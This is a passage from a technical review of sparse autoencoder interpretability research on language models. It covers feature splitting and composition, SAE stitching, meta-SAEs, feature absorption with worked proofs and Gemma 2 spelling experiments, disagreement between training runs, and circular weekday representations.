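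This result and the calculation for coloured shapes seem to conflict because they assume different objectives. Peng and colleagues limit how many latents can be active and impose no further penalty on activity. If the limit is high enough to include every feature present, a compound latent offers no advantage. Their proof also requires that any two features sometimes occur apart, though they extend it to some hierarchies.

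They trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match, meaning a cosine of at least 0.7, in every larger dictionary. But a narrower latent could also pass this test. In the earlier example of a concept with three sub-cases and $a = 0.3$, the single latent has a cosine of 0.97 with each of the three that replace it. Correlation between activation values is a stricter test, because a latent that fires on only a third of a broad latent's inputs would typically have a correlation of about 0.58 with it, too low to count as a match. By this measure, 60% of latents persisted in one model and 66% in the other, which is good evidence that many broad latents survive.

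Some of the others were mixtures. One latent in a dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, which the dictionary of 131,072 represented with separate latents. A latent for the prefix "a" became less accurate at medium dictionary sizes and recovered at larger ones. This dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use more latents at a time, so the sparsity limit had probably caused it. These results support the existence of atomic features in text embeddings, but a language model's internal activations may be organised differently.

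### Stitching two dictionaries together

A larger dictionary may also contain information that the smaller one lacks altogether. Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to separate this new information from new versions of old latents. They move latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changes. They used their eight GPT-2 small dictionaries and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The procedure has four steps:

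1. For each latent in the larger dictionary, find the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one, measured by cosine.
2. Call the latent novel if this cosine is below a threshold, and a reconstruction latent if it is above. The threshold was 0.7 for GPT-2 small and 0.4 for Gemma.
3. Add the novel latents to the smaller dictionary.
4. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller dictionary that exceeds the threshold. Then swap each connected group as a whole, removing the old latents and inserting the new ones.

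The last step is a swap because adding a near-duplicate would count the same information twice. If the smaller dictionary already reconstructs "blue" at full strength, adding a second latent for blue makes the blue component of the reconstruction too large.

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, derived the thresholds by adding each of the 1,536 latents in the second GPT-2 dictionary to the smallest dictionary, one at a time.

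| Type of latent | Error fell | Error rose |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (cosine up to 0.7) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction (cosine above 0.7) | 281 | 598 |

By this criterion, 657 of the 1,536 latents, or 43%, had no close match in the smaller dictionary. Adding all of them to that dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Differences between training runs are unlikely to explain so many unmatched latents, since 94% of latents had a match when Leask and colleagues compared dictionaries of the same size. The boundary between the two types is less certain. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and almost a third of the reconstruction latents also reduced the error, so they must have added some information.

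One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary respond to "suggest" and "note", to "surely" and "no doubt", and to words about protection and security. The highest cosine similarity is only 0.35. On inputs where the "make sure" latent is active, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, compared with 0.29 for the larger dictionary. The smaller dictionary appears to be missing something specific to this phrase that splitting its existing latents would not supply.

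Leask and colleagues also used stitching to move step by step through dictionaries of increasing size, from 768 latents to 12,288. Adding novel latents lowered the error and raised L0, while the later swaps lowered L0. Most swaps raised the error when made on their own, but within the full sequence they lowered it on average. These results fit the idea that the extra latents in larger dictionaries both cover new information and describe old information more sparsely.

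Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary, which Leask and colleagues take as a sign of composition. The geometry supports this only in some cases. A compound of two equally strong features at right angles has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.707$ with each, just above the threshold. But a latent can also resemble two latents in the smaller dictionary because those two are similar to each other, as in the earlier example with six sub-cases.

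A compound of three equally strong features has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so the method would classify it as novel. But adding such a latent to a dictionary that already had those features should usually raise the error, and only 29 of the 657 novel latents did. Most of them therefore seem to be more than new combinations of existing features.

Bussmann and Leask also built a dictionary by collecting novel latents from several sizes and retraining the decoder. With 40,214 latents, it reconstructed activations with less error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304. But the combined dictionaries also used many more latents per input. One with about 10,500 latents had an L0 of 110, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary of similar size, so the lower error is not clear evidence that the collected latents were a better set.

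### Taking "Einstein" apart

If the latents of a large dictionary are compounds, researchers should be able to break them down. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries. It reconstructs each direction from an average of about four of its 2,304 meta-latents.

The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. By a rough calculation, the best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions. The latents therefore share a lot of structure.

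The latent for Albert Einstein has six meta-latents, which respond to

- science and scientists;
- famous people;
- space and astronomy;
- German names and words;
- electricity;
- words starting with a capital E.

The direction for Einstein is approximately a weighted sum of these six directions, plus a remainder. The list mixes facts about Einstein with the spelling of his name, and other decompositions are similar. The meta-latents for rugby include references to Ireland and words starting with "R", and those for the Android operating system include Californian cities. The parts are therefore components that the concept's direction shares with the directions of many other latents, rather than a definition of the concept.

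To test whether the decompositions make sense, Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five descriptions. It chose correctly in 73% of 1,000 trials, against 20% expected by chance. The other four options were random latents, so a rough idea of the topic would often have been enough. Each meta-latent's description was also based on the latents on which it was active, including the one being tested. The result shows that the decompositions carry recognisable meaning, but not that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from these parts.

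The meta-latents also resemble latents in ordinary dictionaries of a similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the closest ones from such dictionaries and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. They infer that latents in larger dictionaries are compositions of latents in smaller ones. But Bricken and colleagues' reading predicts a similar result, because a small dictionary and a meta-SAE would both pick out the part that a cluster of narrow features shares. In the earlier example with $a = 0.3$, the shared part makes up 92% of the squared length of each narrow direction.

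The degree of sharing also depends on how researchers train the dictionary. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares BatchTopK dictionaries with nested dictionaries of several sizes trained together. At the largest size, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the nested ones. Sharing increased with dictionary size for BatchTopK but stayed roughly constant for the nested design, so some of the compound structure comes from the training method rather than the model.

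The claim that latents are not atomic calls for caution for further reasons. Almost half the variance in the decoder directions remains unexplained. If the average decoder direction is close to zero, explaining 55% of the variance corresponds to a cosine of about 0.74, or an angle of 42°, between a typical direction and its reconstruction. The six meta-latents for Einstein would also fit any other famous German scientist whose name starts with E. The difference between Einstein and such a person must lie in the exact weights or in the unexplained remainder, which may itself be a unit.

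Researchers must also choose the size of the meta-dictionary, so a meta-SAE does not remove the difficulty of choosing a dictionary size. With 49,152 meta-latents, it could copy every direction and make every latent appear atomic. With far fewer, it has to build the latents from shared parts, even if that means discarding what is distinctive about each one. Leask and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do not identify canonical units and are unsure whether such units exist. They recommend trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

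Even a perfect decomposition of the Einstein latent's direction would not show how the network uses it. Later layers receive the same activation vector whether a researcher describes it with one Einstein latent or six meta-latents. A layer that reads the German component could respond to Einstein, Bach and Berlin alike, while another that supplies facts about relativity may need to respond to Einstein specifically. In *MetaSAEs*, Levinson (2026) penalises decomposable latents during training but accepts that Einstein may still warrant a separate latent.

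Interventions could test both possibilities. If removing the German component changed the model's answer about Einstein's birthplace but not about his profession, that would be evidence that the model uses the component separately. If removing the remainder made the model confuse him with other German physicists, that would be evidence that it also represents him as an individual. The same model could show both results, in which case "Einstein" would be a compound in some of its computations and a single unit in others.

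## Feature absorption: how a general concept acquires exceptions

A dictionary can also have a latent for a general concept that fails to fire on some instances of it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named this effect feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Their main example is a latent for words that start with S. In one test prompt, it fires on every S word except "short". A separate latent for "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the direction for "starts with S". The reconstruction still contains the information that "short" starts with S, but anyone who reads only the S latent will miss it.

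Feature absorption depends on a hierarchy, in which a specific feature (the child) never occurs without a general one (the parent). For example, "short" is one of many words that start with S. If a dictionary has a separate latent for each feature, the word "short" activates both. If the S direction is added to the "short" latent, the S latent can be switched off for that word. One fewer latent is then active, and the reconstruction is just as accurate.

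### A small example in numbers

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in artificial data. They trained an SAE with four latents on four features of strength 1, whose directions were at right angles to one another in a 50-dimensional space. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features occur only when the common one did. The common feature's latent now switched off whenever the rarer feature was present, and the rarer feature's latent pointed along the sum of the two features' directions. The SAE still recovered the other two features.

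The following calculation, which does not come from the paper, uses these frequencies to illustrate the size of the saving. Let $p$ be the parent's direction and $c$ the child's, and ignore the other two features. The activation is then $p$ on 20% of inputs, $p + c$ on 5%, and zero on the rest. Decoder directions have length 1.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the parent latent | $p$ | $p$ |
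| Direction of the child latent | $c$ | $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ |
| Activations for $p$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations for $p + c$ | 1 and 1 | 0 and $\sqrt{2}$ |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| Average L0 | 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |
| Average L1 | 0.30 | 0.20 + 1.41 × 0.05 ≈ 0.27 |
| Recall of the parent latent | 100% | 80% |

Recall is the share of a concept's cases on which the latent fires. Precision is the share of the latent's firings that are correct. The gap is hard to notice because precision is 100% in both columns, so every example on which the latent fires fits its label.

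The child latent in the right-hand column has the same form as the "blue square" latent in the earlier example of composition. But absorption requires no extra latents. The child never occurs without its parent, so the compound latent can replace the child's own latent. A larger dictionary therefore does not remove the incentive for absorption.

### The proof

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the loss for any parent and child of this kind. They consider a family of dictionaries that differ in one number, $\delta$, which runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The parent latent has encoder weights $p - \delta c$ and decoder direction $p$. The child latent has encoder weights $c$ and decoder direction $c + \delta p$. There are no biases.

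- If only the parent is present, the activations are 1 and 0, and the reconstruction is $p$.
- If both are present, the activations are $1 - \delta$ and 1, and the reconstruction is $(1-\delta)p + c + \delta p = p + c$.
- If neither is present, both activations are 0.

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$. If the parent occurs with frequency $q_p$ and the child with frequency $q_c$, the average L1 is

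$$q_p + q_c(1 - \delta).$$

This falls steadily as $\delta$ rises, so the loss is lowest at full absorption whenever the child occurs at all.

With the example's frequencies, the formula's value falls from 0.30 to 0.25 rather than 0.27, because the proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer, so the latent can fire less strongly. If the direction must keep a length of 1, the two activations for $p + c$ add up to $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$. This sum also keeps falling as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, from 2 to about 1.41, so the conclusion holds either way.

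The proof compares dictionaries within one family, so it does not show that full absorption is the best of all possible dictionaries. It also assumes that both features have a fixed strength. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) gives the more general condition that the two features' strengths must be proportional where they occur together. A single latent adds $p$ and $c$ in a fixed ratio, so it can replace both without error only if their strengths keep that ratio.

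When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent feature's strength, they found what they call partial absorption. The parent latent, now a small correction to the child latent, fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. Partial absorption also appeared when the hierarchy was imperfect. When the child occurred alone 5% of the time, the parent latent fired at 0.67 with the child present and at 1 with it absent.

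Absorption can occur without an L1 penalty. The researchers also found clear absorption in a BatchTopK dictionary, where turning off the parent latent lets another latent be active instead, which improves the reconstruction.

### First letters in Gemma 2

To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues chose a general concept for which they knew the right answer in every case, the first letter of a word. Their prompts gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters and ended with an unfinished line about a new word, such as "dog has the first letter:". They trained a linear probe for each of the 26 letters on the model's activations at the new word. They then examined SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's.

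No dictionary matched the probes on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in very sparse dictionaries, and the reverse in denser ones. The best sparsity also differed between letters, so no single setting would have fixed the problem.

In a layer 3 dictionary with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, latent 6510 responds to words that start with S and has an F1 of 0.81. It stays off for "short", although the model can spell that word and the S probe classifies it correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar tokens, fires instead. Its direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction.

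The researchers then tested whether the model uses this component. They set one latent at a time to zero and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other letters. The fall was more than 6 for latent 1085 and well below 0.5 for every other latent. When they removed only the S-probe component from the direction of latent 1085 and repeated the test, the large effect disappeared. The model's answer therefore depended on the S component of this latent and not on whatever else the latent represents about "short".

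This is strong evidence, for one word, that the fault is in the dictionary, not the model. Gemma's activation for "short" contains the S direction, and later layers use it. The SAE assigns that direction to a latent that nobody would check for spelling.

Absorption could also make latents unreliable for editing a model. In another experiment, Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and switched on the latent for a different letter. In the best dictionaries, for layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer. But the effect varied widely between words, with the answer changing completely for some and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, though they did not test whether it was the cause.

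### Telling absorption from ordinary splitting

Some letters had more than one latent for reasons that were easy to understand. In a layer 0 dictionary, for example, latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues regard this kind of splitting as harmless, because both latents are easy to identify and a researcher may even prefer to have them separate.

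They detect such splits with k-sparse probing, which tests how well a small number of latents predicts a concept. They train a probe on all latents with an L1 penalty, keep the $k$ latents with the largest weights, and train a new probe on those alone. They then increase $k$ by one repeatedly, and count each added latent as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. For the letter L, going from one latent to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. For N, adding a second latent barely changed F1.

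The latents that pass this test are the letter's main latents. The absorption rate measures how often another latent takes over from them:

1. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent.
2. For each of these words, estimate how much the model's answer would suffer if each active latent were zero.
3. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.
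4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly.

The researchers set these thresholds by inspecting examples. They report that F1 thresholds from 0.01 to 0.05 and leads from 0.5 to 3.0 should work about as well.

The boundary between splitting and absorption is less clear than the procedure suggests. In the worked example, the parent latent has a recall of 80% and perfect precision, which gives an F1 of 0.89. Adding the child latent raises F1 to 1. This increase is well above the 0.03 threshold, so k-sparse probing would count this clear case of absorption as a harmless split. Starting from the same recall, a specific latent counts as a split if it covers at least about 5% of the concept's cases. The word "short" makes up a much smaller share of S words, so its latent does not count as one. The test therefore separates latents by how much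 of the general concept they take over, although the mechanism may be the same.

Absorption can turn into splitting. If specific latents took over every S word, the general latent would have nothing left to respond to, and the dictionary would contain only the parts. Partial absorption is more misleading than a complete split, because readers can tell from labels such as "lower-case l" and "upper-case L" that a feature has been divided, but they can't tell from the label "starts with S" that the latent doesn't respond to "short".

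Splitting is also easier to undo than absorption. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* models pure splitting as dividing one latent's inputs among several latents with the same direction, so adding up their contributions restores the original latent exactly. After absorption, adding the "short" latent to the S latent restores the missing information about the letter, but it also adds everything else the "short" latent represents about the word.

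### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every dictionary they tested. In Gemma Scope, the rate was higher in wider dictionaries and in sparser ones, with no obvious pattern across layers. The rate varied widely from letter to letter. They also found absorption in dictionaries, some with a TopK design, that they trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

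The effect of width is consistent with this mechanism, because a wider dictionary has room for more latents that respond to single words, and each of them can absorb the letter. As these specific latents multiply, the general ones may become less reliable, contrary to the usual expectation that a larger dictionary gives a more accurate picture.

The absorption rate has two main weaknesses. It stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter from the word's position to the end of the prompt, and removing a latent at the word no longer affects the answer. The rate is also probably an underestimate. It requires the main latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to dominate, so it misses partial absorption and cases where several latents jointly absorb the feature.

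*SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses a revised measure that covers both of these cases. Its developers had inspected latents by hand and found absorption that the original measure missed. They also replaced the test of removing latents with a direct calculation. If latent $j$ has activation $f_j$ and decoder direction $d_j$, and the probe's direction is $w$, the latent's share of the letter information in activation $x$ is

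$$\frac{f_j\,(d_j \cdot w)}{x \cdot w}.$$

*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes this version as more consistent across layers. However, this version no longer shows whether the model uses the information, which was the strongest part of the original evidence.

### Concepts other than spelling

Most measurements of absorption still use the first-letter task. *Tree SAE* (2026), for instance, evaluates a new design with that task and the same 0.03 threshold. Spelling is a convenient but unusual test case, because a word's first letter has little to do with its meaning. It would be useful to know whether a latent for "colour" also fails to activate on particular colours.

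In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) extended the revised measure to ten families of concepts: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. They did this as part of testing a design meant to reduce absorption. For each family, they trained a probe on GPT-2 small's activations for ordinary text and checked whether the family's main latents accounted for what the probe detected. The results for two standard designs, each with 24,576 latents, are averages over three training runs.

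| | L0 = 60 | L0 = 120 | L0 = 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **TopK** | | | |
| First letters, mean absorption | 11.6% | 21.7% | 23.1% |
| First letters, full absorption | 22.0% | 22.8% | 17.8% |
| Concept families, mean absorption | 49.2% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Concept families, full absorption | 27.1% | 25.0% | 20.6% |
| **BatchTopK** | | | |
| First letters, mean absorption | 9.1% | 25.3% | 32.4% |
| First letters, full absorption | 14.8% | 21.4% | 28.1% |
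| Concept families, mean absorption | 48.8% | 55.2% | 65.9% |
| Concept families, full absorption | 30.0% | 29.6% | 27.2% |

Mean absorption is the share of the probe's signal that other latents supply when the main latents don't supply all of it. Full absorption is the share of cases in which none of the main latents activate and another latent supplies at least 40% of the signal. Full absorption can be higher than mean absorption because it includes latents that are less closely aligned with the probe.

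Absorption thus also occurs outside spelling. In these dictionaries, latents other than the main ones supplied about half of the signal for families such as weekdays and colours, a larger share than for letters. Part of this may be ordinary splitting, because a family can have up to 16 members and a latent for a rarer member may add too little to F1 to count as a main latent. The figures also vary considerably between runs, and for TopK at an L0 of 120, the mean for families has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points.

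The trends that Dalili and Mahdavi found conflict with those that Chanin and colleagues reported. Mean absorption rises as their dictionaries become less sparse, whereas in Gemma Scope the sparser dictionaries had more absorption. Dalili and Mahdavi also tested dictionaries half and twice as wide and found no consistent effect of width. The different measures may explain some of the conflict, since more active latents create more opportunities to share a signal. They cannot explain all of it, because full absorption of first letters also rises as BatchTopK dictionaries become less sparse. The models and SAE designs differ as well. The existence of absorption is therefore much better established than its relation to dictionary size and sparsity.

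### Are the specific concepts really inside the general one?

The proof assumes that the child never occurs without the parent. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, question whether this holds in real dictionaries. They ran about 169,000 tokens through Gemma 2 2B and recorded where the latents of 36 *SAEBench* dictionaries fired. They found 7,067 absorbing latents. If absorption is between a parent and its child, they argue, the tokens on which the absorbing latent fires should be among those on which the parent latent fires. No absorbing latent had even 70% of its tokens among the parent latent's.

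This result is less decisive than it looks. Absorption means that the parent latent does not fire where the absorbing latent does. When absorption is thorough, the two sets of tokens therefore will not overlap, even if one concept contains the other.

Checking the tokens' actual letters avoids the problem and also supports the objection. In the dictionaries with the most absorption, about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fire do not start with the letter in question. In one dictionary, the main S latent misses 682 test tokens, and a single other latent absorbs 306 of them. That other latent fires on 4,379 tokens, only 56% of which start with S. The rest contain "st" elsewhere, as in "RestController". The latent seems to represent "st" anywhere in a token, a concept that overlaps with "starts with S" but is not a special case of it. Other absorbing latents respond to a word and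 its translations, such as "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor", which do not share a first letter.

Chanin and colleagues' proof does not cover such cases. In their test, absorption was only partial when the child occurred alone 5% of the time, and in the "st" example the child occurs alone 44% of the time. Other latents may also have crowded out the S latent in that example, because the dictionary is a TopK design limited to 40 active latents. The "short" latent, which fires on variants of one word, fits the original account better. Real dictionaries probably contain absorption from both strict hierarchies, as with "short", and looser overlaps, as with "st".

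*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) also suggests that strict hierarchies are rare. It examined 916 links in which one feature appeared to contain another, and classified 99.6% of them as cases where one feature merely predicts the other's context. But it classified them by checking whether the two features shared at least half of their top eight tokens. A latent for S words and a latent for "short" would almost certainly fail that test, so the figure is weak evidence of how common absorption could be.

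Zhang, Lin and colleagues also found that most gaps have causes other than absorption. Across their dictionaries, only 19% of the tokens that a letter's main latent missed were cases of absorption. Some very sparse dictionaries had no latent for the letter, and in other cases the model encoded the letter weakly. The main latents also missed 327 Indonesian verbs that the probe classified correctly, and other latents had absorbed only seven of them. The number of cases a latent misses therefore does not measure absorption, and a training method that prevented absorption would still leave many missed cases.

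### When a general latent replaces the specific ones

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that specific concepts, such as apple, banana and pear, collapse into one shared direction for fruit. This is nearly the opposite of what happens to "short", where a specific latent takes over the general meaning.

They ask when the collapse lowers the loss. Their model has the same form as the earlier worked example of splitting: each child has the direction $v + \alpha r_i$, with a shared part $v$ and a specific part $r_i$ of strength $\alpha$. If $k$ children are active at once, the activation is the sum of their directions, which contains $k$ copies of $v$. The loss is the squared error plus $\lambda$ for every active latent, and there are two ways to encode the input:

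- One latent for each child reconstructs the input perfectly and costs $\lambda k$.
- A single latent for $v$ costs only $\lambda$ but loses all the specific parts, for an error of $\alpha^2 k$.

The shared latent is at least as good when $\alpha^2 k + \lambda \le \lambda k$, which gives the boundary

$$\lambda = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.5$, the boundary is at $\lambda = 0.5$ with two active children and about 0.33 with four, and it approaches $\alpha^2 = 0.25$ as the number of active children grows. With only one active child there is no boundary, because both options use one latent and only the child's own latent is exact. A token that names a single fruit is closer to this last case, where specific latents always give the lower loss, as in the earlier calculation for splitting.

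The formula does not predict when an S latent will start to miss words. This kind of absorption keeps reconstruction perfect, so in Chanin and colleagues' model any positive penalty favours it and there is no threshold. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this difference and list their own notion separately. They also note that the theorem compares only the two pure strategies, while a trained dictionary can contain both a shared latent and specific ones.

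Their evidence from artificial data is good but limited. A direct calculation of the two costs matched the boundary in all 30 settings they tried, which is expected because the boundary follows from those costs. TopK SAEs trained on the same kind of data came close to the boundary in 12 of 16 settings.

The evidence from a language model is weaker. Before testing 50 families of nouns in Pythia-160m, a small open model, the researchers predicted that the higher a family's estimated boundary, the less its members would share a single strongest latent. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower and found +0.41. They traced much of this result to family size, because a latent is less likely to be the strongest for every member of a large family.

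They then developed a new measure, which compares how well the dictionary's directions match the family's shared direction and those of its members. On families not used to develop it, the correlations were −0.61 in layer 6 and −0.91 in layer 11, and random groups of nouns did not show the same correlations. But the estimate uses family size instead of the number of active children. With family size held constant, the estimate varies only with $\alpha$. The result therefore shows that the shared direction is less prominent in families whose members differ more, which we would expect whether or not the boundary exists.

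## Why repeated training runs give different dictionaries

The dictionaries compared so far differed in size, sparsity or design, but two dictionaries can also disagree when every setting is the same. Training starts from random weights, which the computer generates from a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. With about 131,000 latents on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the latents in one run had a counterpart in the other. With 32,768 latents on a layer of Pythia 160M, 42% did.

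The random seed contains no information about the language model, so if SAE training reliably found a set of canonical units, changing the seed would change only their order.

### Matching latents between runs

The order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary, so latent 500 in one dictionary has no particular connection to latent 500 in another. Paulo and Belrose paired the latents of different dictionaries with the Hungarian algorithm, which gives each latent exactly one partner and maximizes the average cosine similarity of the pairs. They did this separately for the encoder weights and the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner both times and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. They call the other latents orphans.

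A cosine threshold of 0.7, an angle of about 46°, is strict enough to rule out chance matches. In a space of 768 dimensions, the best match among 32,768 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.15. But latents for different sub-cases of one concept may point in nearly the same direction, so they can be counted as shared even though their meanings differ. The test on the encoder weights partly protects against this.

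The share of latents that recur depends more on the threshold for a match than on the matching algorithm. Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share when they matched each latent to its nearest neighbour instead. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) varied the threshold and found that a stricter one always left fewer recurring latents, although the ranking of SAE designs stayed the same. A figure such as "30% are shared" therefore needs to be reported with its threshold.

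The share of latents found in only one run falls slowly as more dictionaries are trained. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a dictionary's latents appeared in no other run, and the trend suggested that this share would level off above zero. Some of these latents are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent matched to it in another run, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, fires on fragments inside longer words. A single run can therefore miss patterns that people would recognise.

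### Which settings make runs agree

Paulo and Belrose found that runs agreed less when dictionaries were larger or had more latents active, and agreed more after longer training. They doubt that absorption is the main cause of disagreement, because earlier work found more absorption in sparser dictionaries and after longer training, both conditions under which runs agree more. This argument depends on the link between absorption and sparsity, which Dalili and Mahdavi's measurements contradict.

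Agreement between runs also depends on the dictionary's design. Dictionaries with a ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK dictionaries, even at the same sparsity. Leask and colleagues used smaller ReLU dictionaries, which helps explain why they found a match for 94% of latents in GPT-2. However, *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) cites work by Song and colleagues that found TopK more consistent. Different shares of dead latents may explain part of the conflict, because training does little to move a latent that never fires towards a counterpart.

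Gerasimov and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison. For their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in another run, counting a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 as a match. They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. The table gives their results for several dictionary designs on the same layer, each with 16,384 latents.

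| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

These results support Paulo and Belrose's ranking. At a similar L0, the ReLU design is more stable but reconstructs less accurately. With an L0 of 91, it reconstructs about as well as TopK does with an L0 of 32 and still has far fewer unstable latents, so poor reconstruction does not fully explain its stability.

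More training reduces this instability but does not remove it. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%.

### Features with more than one dimension

Training runs may disagree partly because some features do not lie along a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation and shift of its coordinates separates it into two statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A location, for example, could be reducible because its latitude and longitude could be independent. A set of dog breeds with one direction for each breed is reducible because only one breed is present at a time.

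Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for irreducible features. They grouped latents with similar decoder directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting points. In GPT-2, the points from one group formed a circle with the days of the week in calendar order, and they found similar circles for months and for years of the twentieth century. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B. By intervening on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that the models use these circles to work out which day or month falls a given time after another.

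An SAE represents a circle inefficiently. If it has only a few widely spaced latents, most points on the circle need two of them at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. It can instead place many latents around the circle, each covering a short arc.

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from the paper. Suppose that points are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, that a dictionary has $N$ evenly spaced directions in the same plane, and that only one latent is active at a time. The worst case is a point halfway between two neighbouring directions, at an angle of $\pi/N$ from each. The best multiple of either direction misses that point by

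$$\sin(\pi/N).$$

The worst error is 0.43 with 7 latents, 0.10 with 30 and 0.03 with 100. The error falls smoothly as $N$ grows, so no value of $N$ stands out as the true number of latents. The whole set can also rotate by any angle without changing the error, so two runs could learn the same plane and the same number of latents but place every latent in a different position.

Such a rotation would not usually make latents count as orphans. With 7 latents, each one is at most 25.7° from the nearest latent in the rotated copy, so their cosine is at least 0.90. The cosine can fall below 0.7 only with three or fewer latents. Runs can disagree much more about features with many dimensions. By a rough calculation, if two runs each placed 1,000 latents at random in a 50-dimensional subspace, a latent and its nearest counterpart would typically have a cosine below 0.5. The circle shows why the choice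 of latents can be arbitrary, but larger subspaces or another cause must explain the low agreement that Paulo and Belrose measured.

### Are the weekdays a continuous circle?

The calculation also assumes that the model uses every point on the circle. Engels and colleagues found some evidence for this, since phrases about the time of day moved a weekday's activation slightly towards the day before or after. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) reproduces these shifts but interprets them differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, explicit clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

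They then moved the activation halfway to the next or previous day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. A change of the same size in a direction outside the plane of the ring moved the prediction by one to two hours. The model seems to represent the time of day, but not as a position between two weekdays.

Moving an activation steadily around the ring in an early layer also changed the model's output in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. In ordinary web text, the surrounding words shifted all seven weekday positions together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, the activations formed seven separate clusters.

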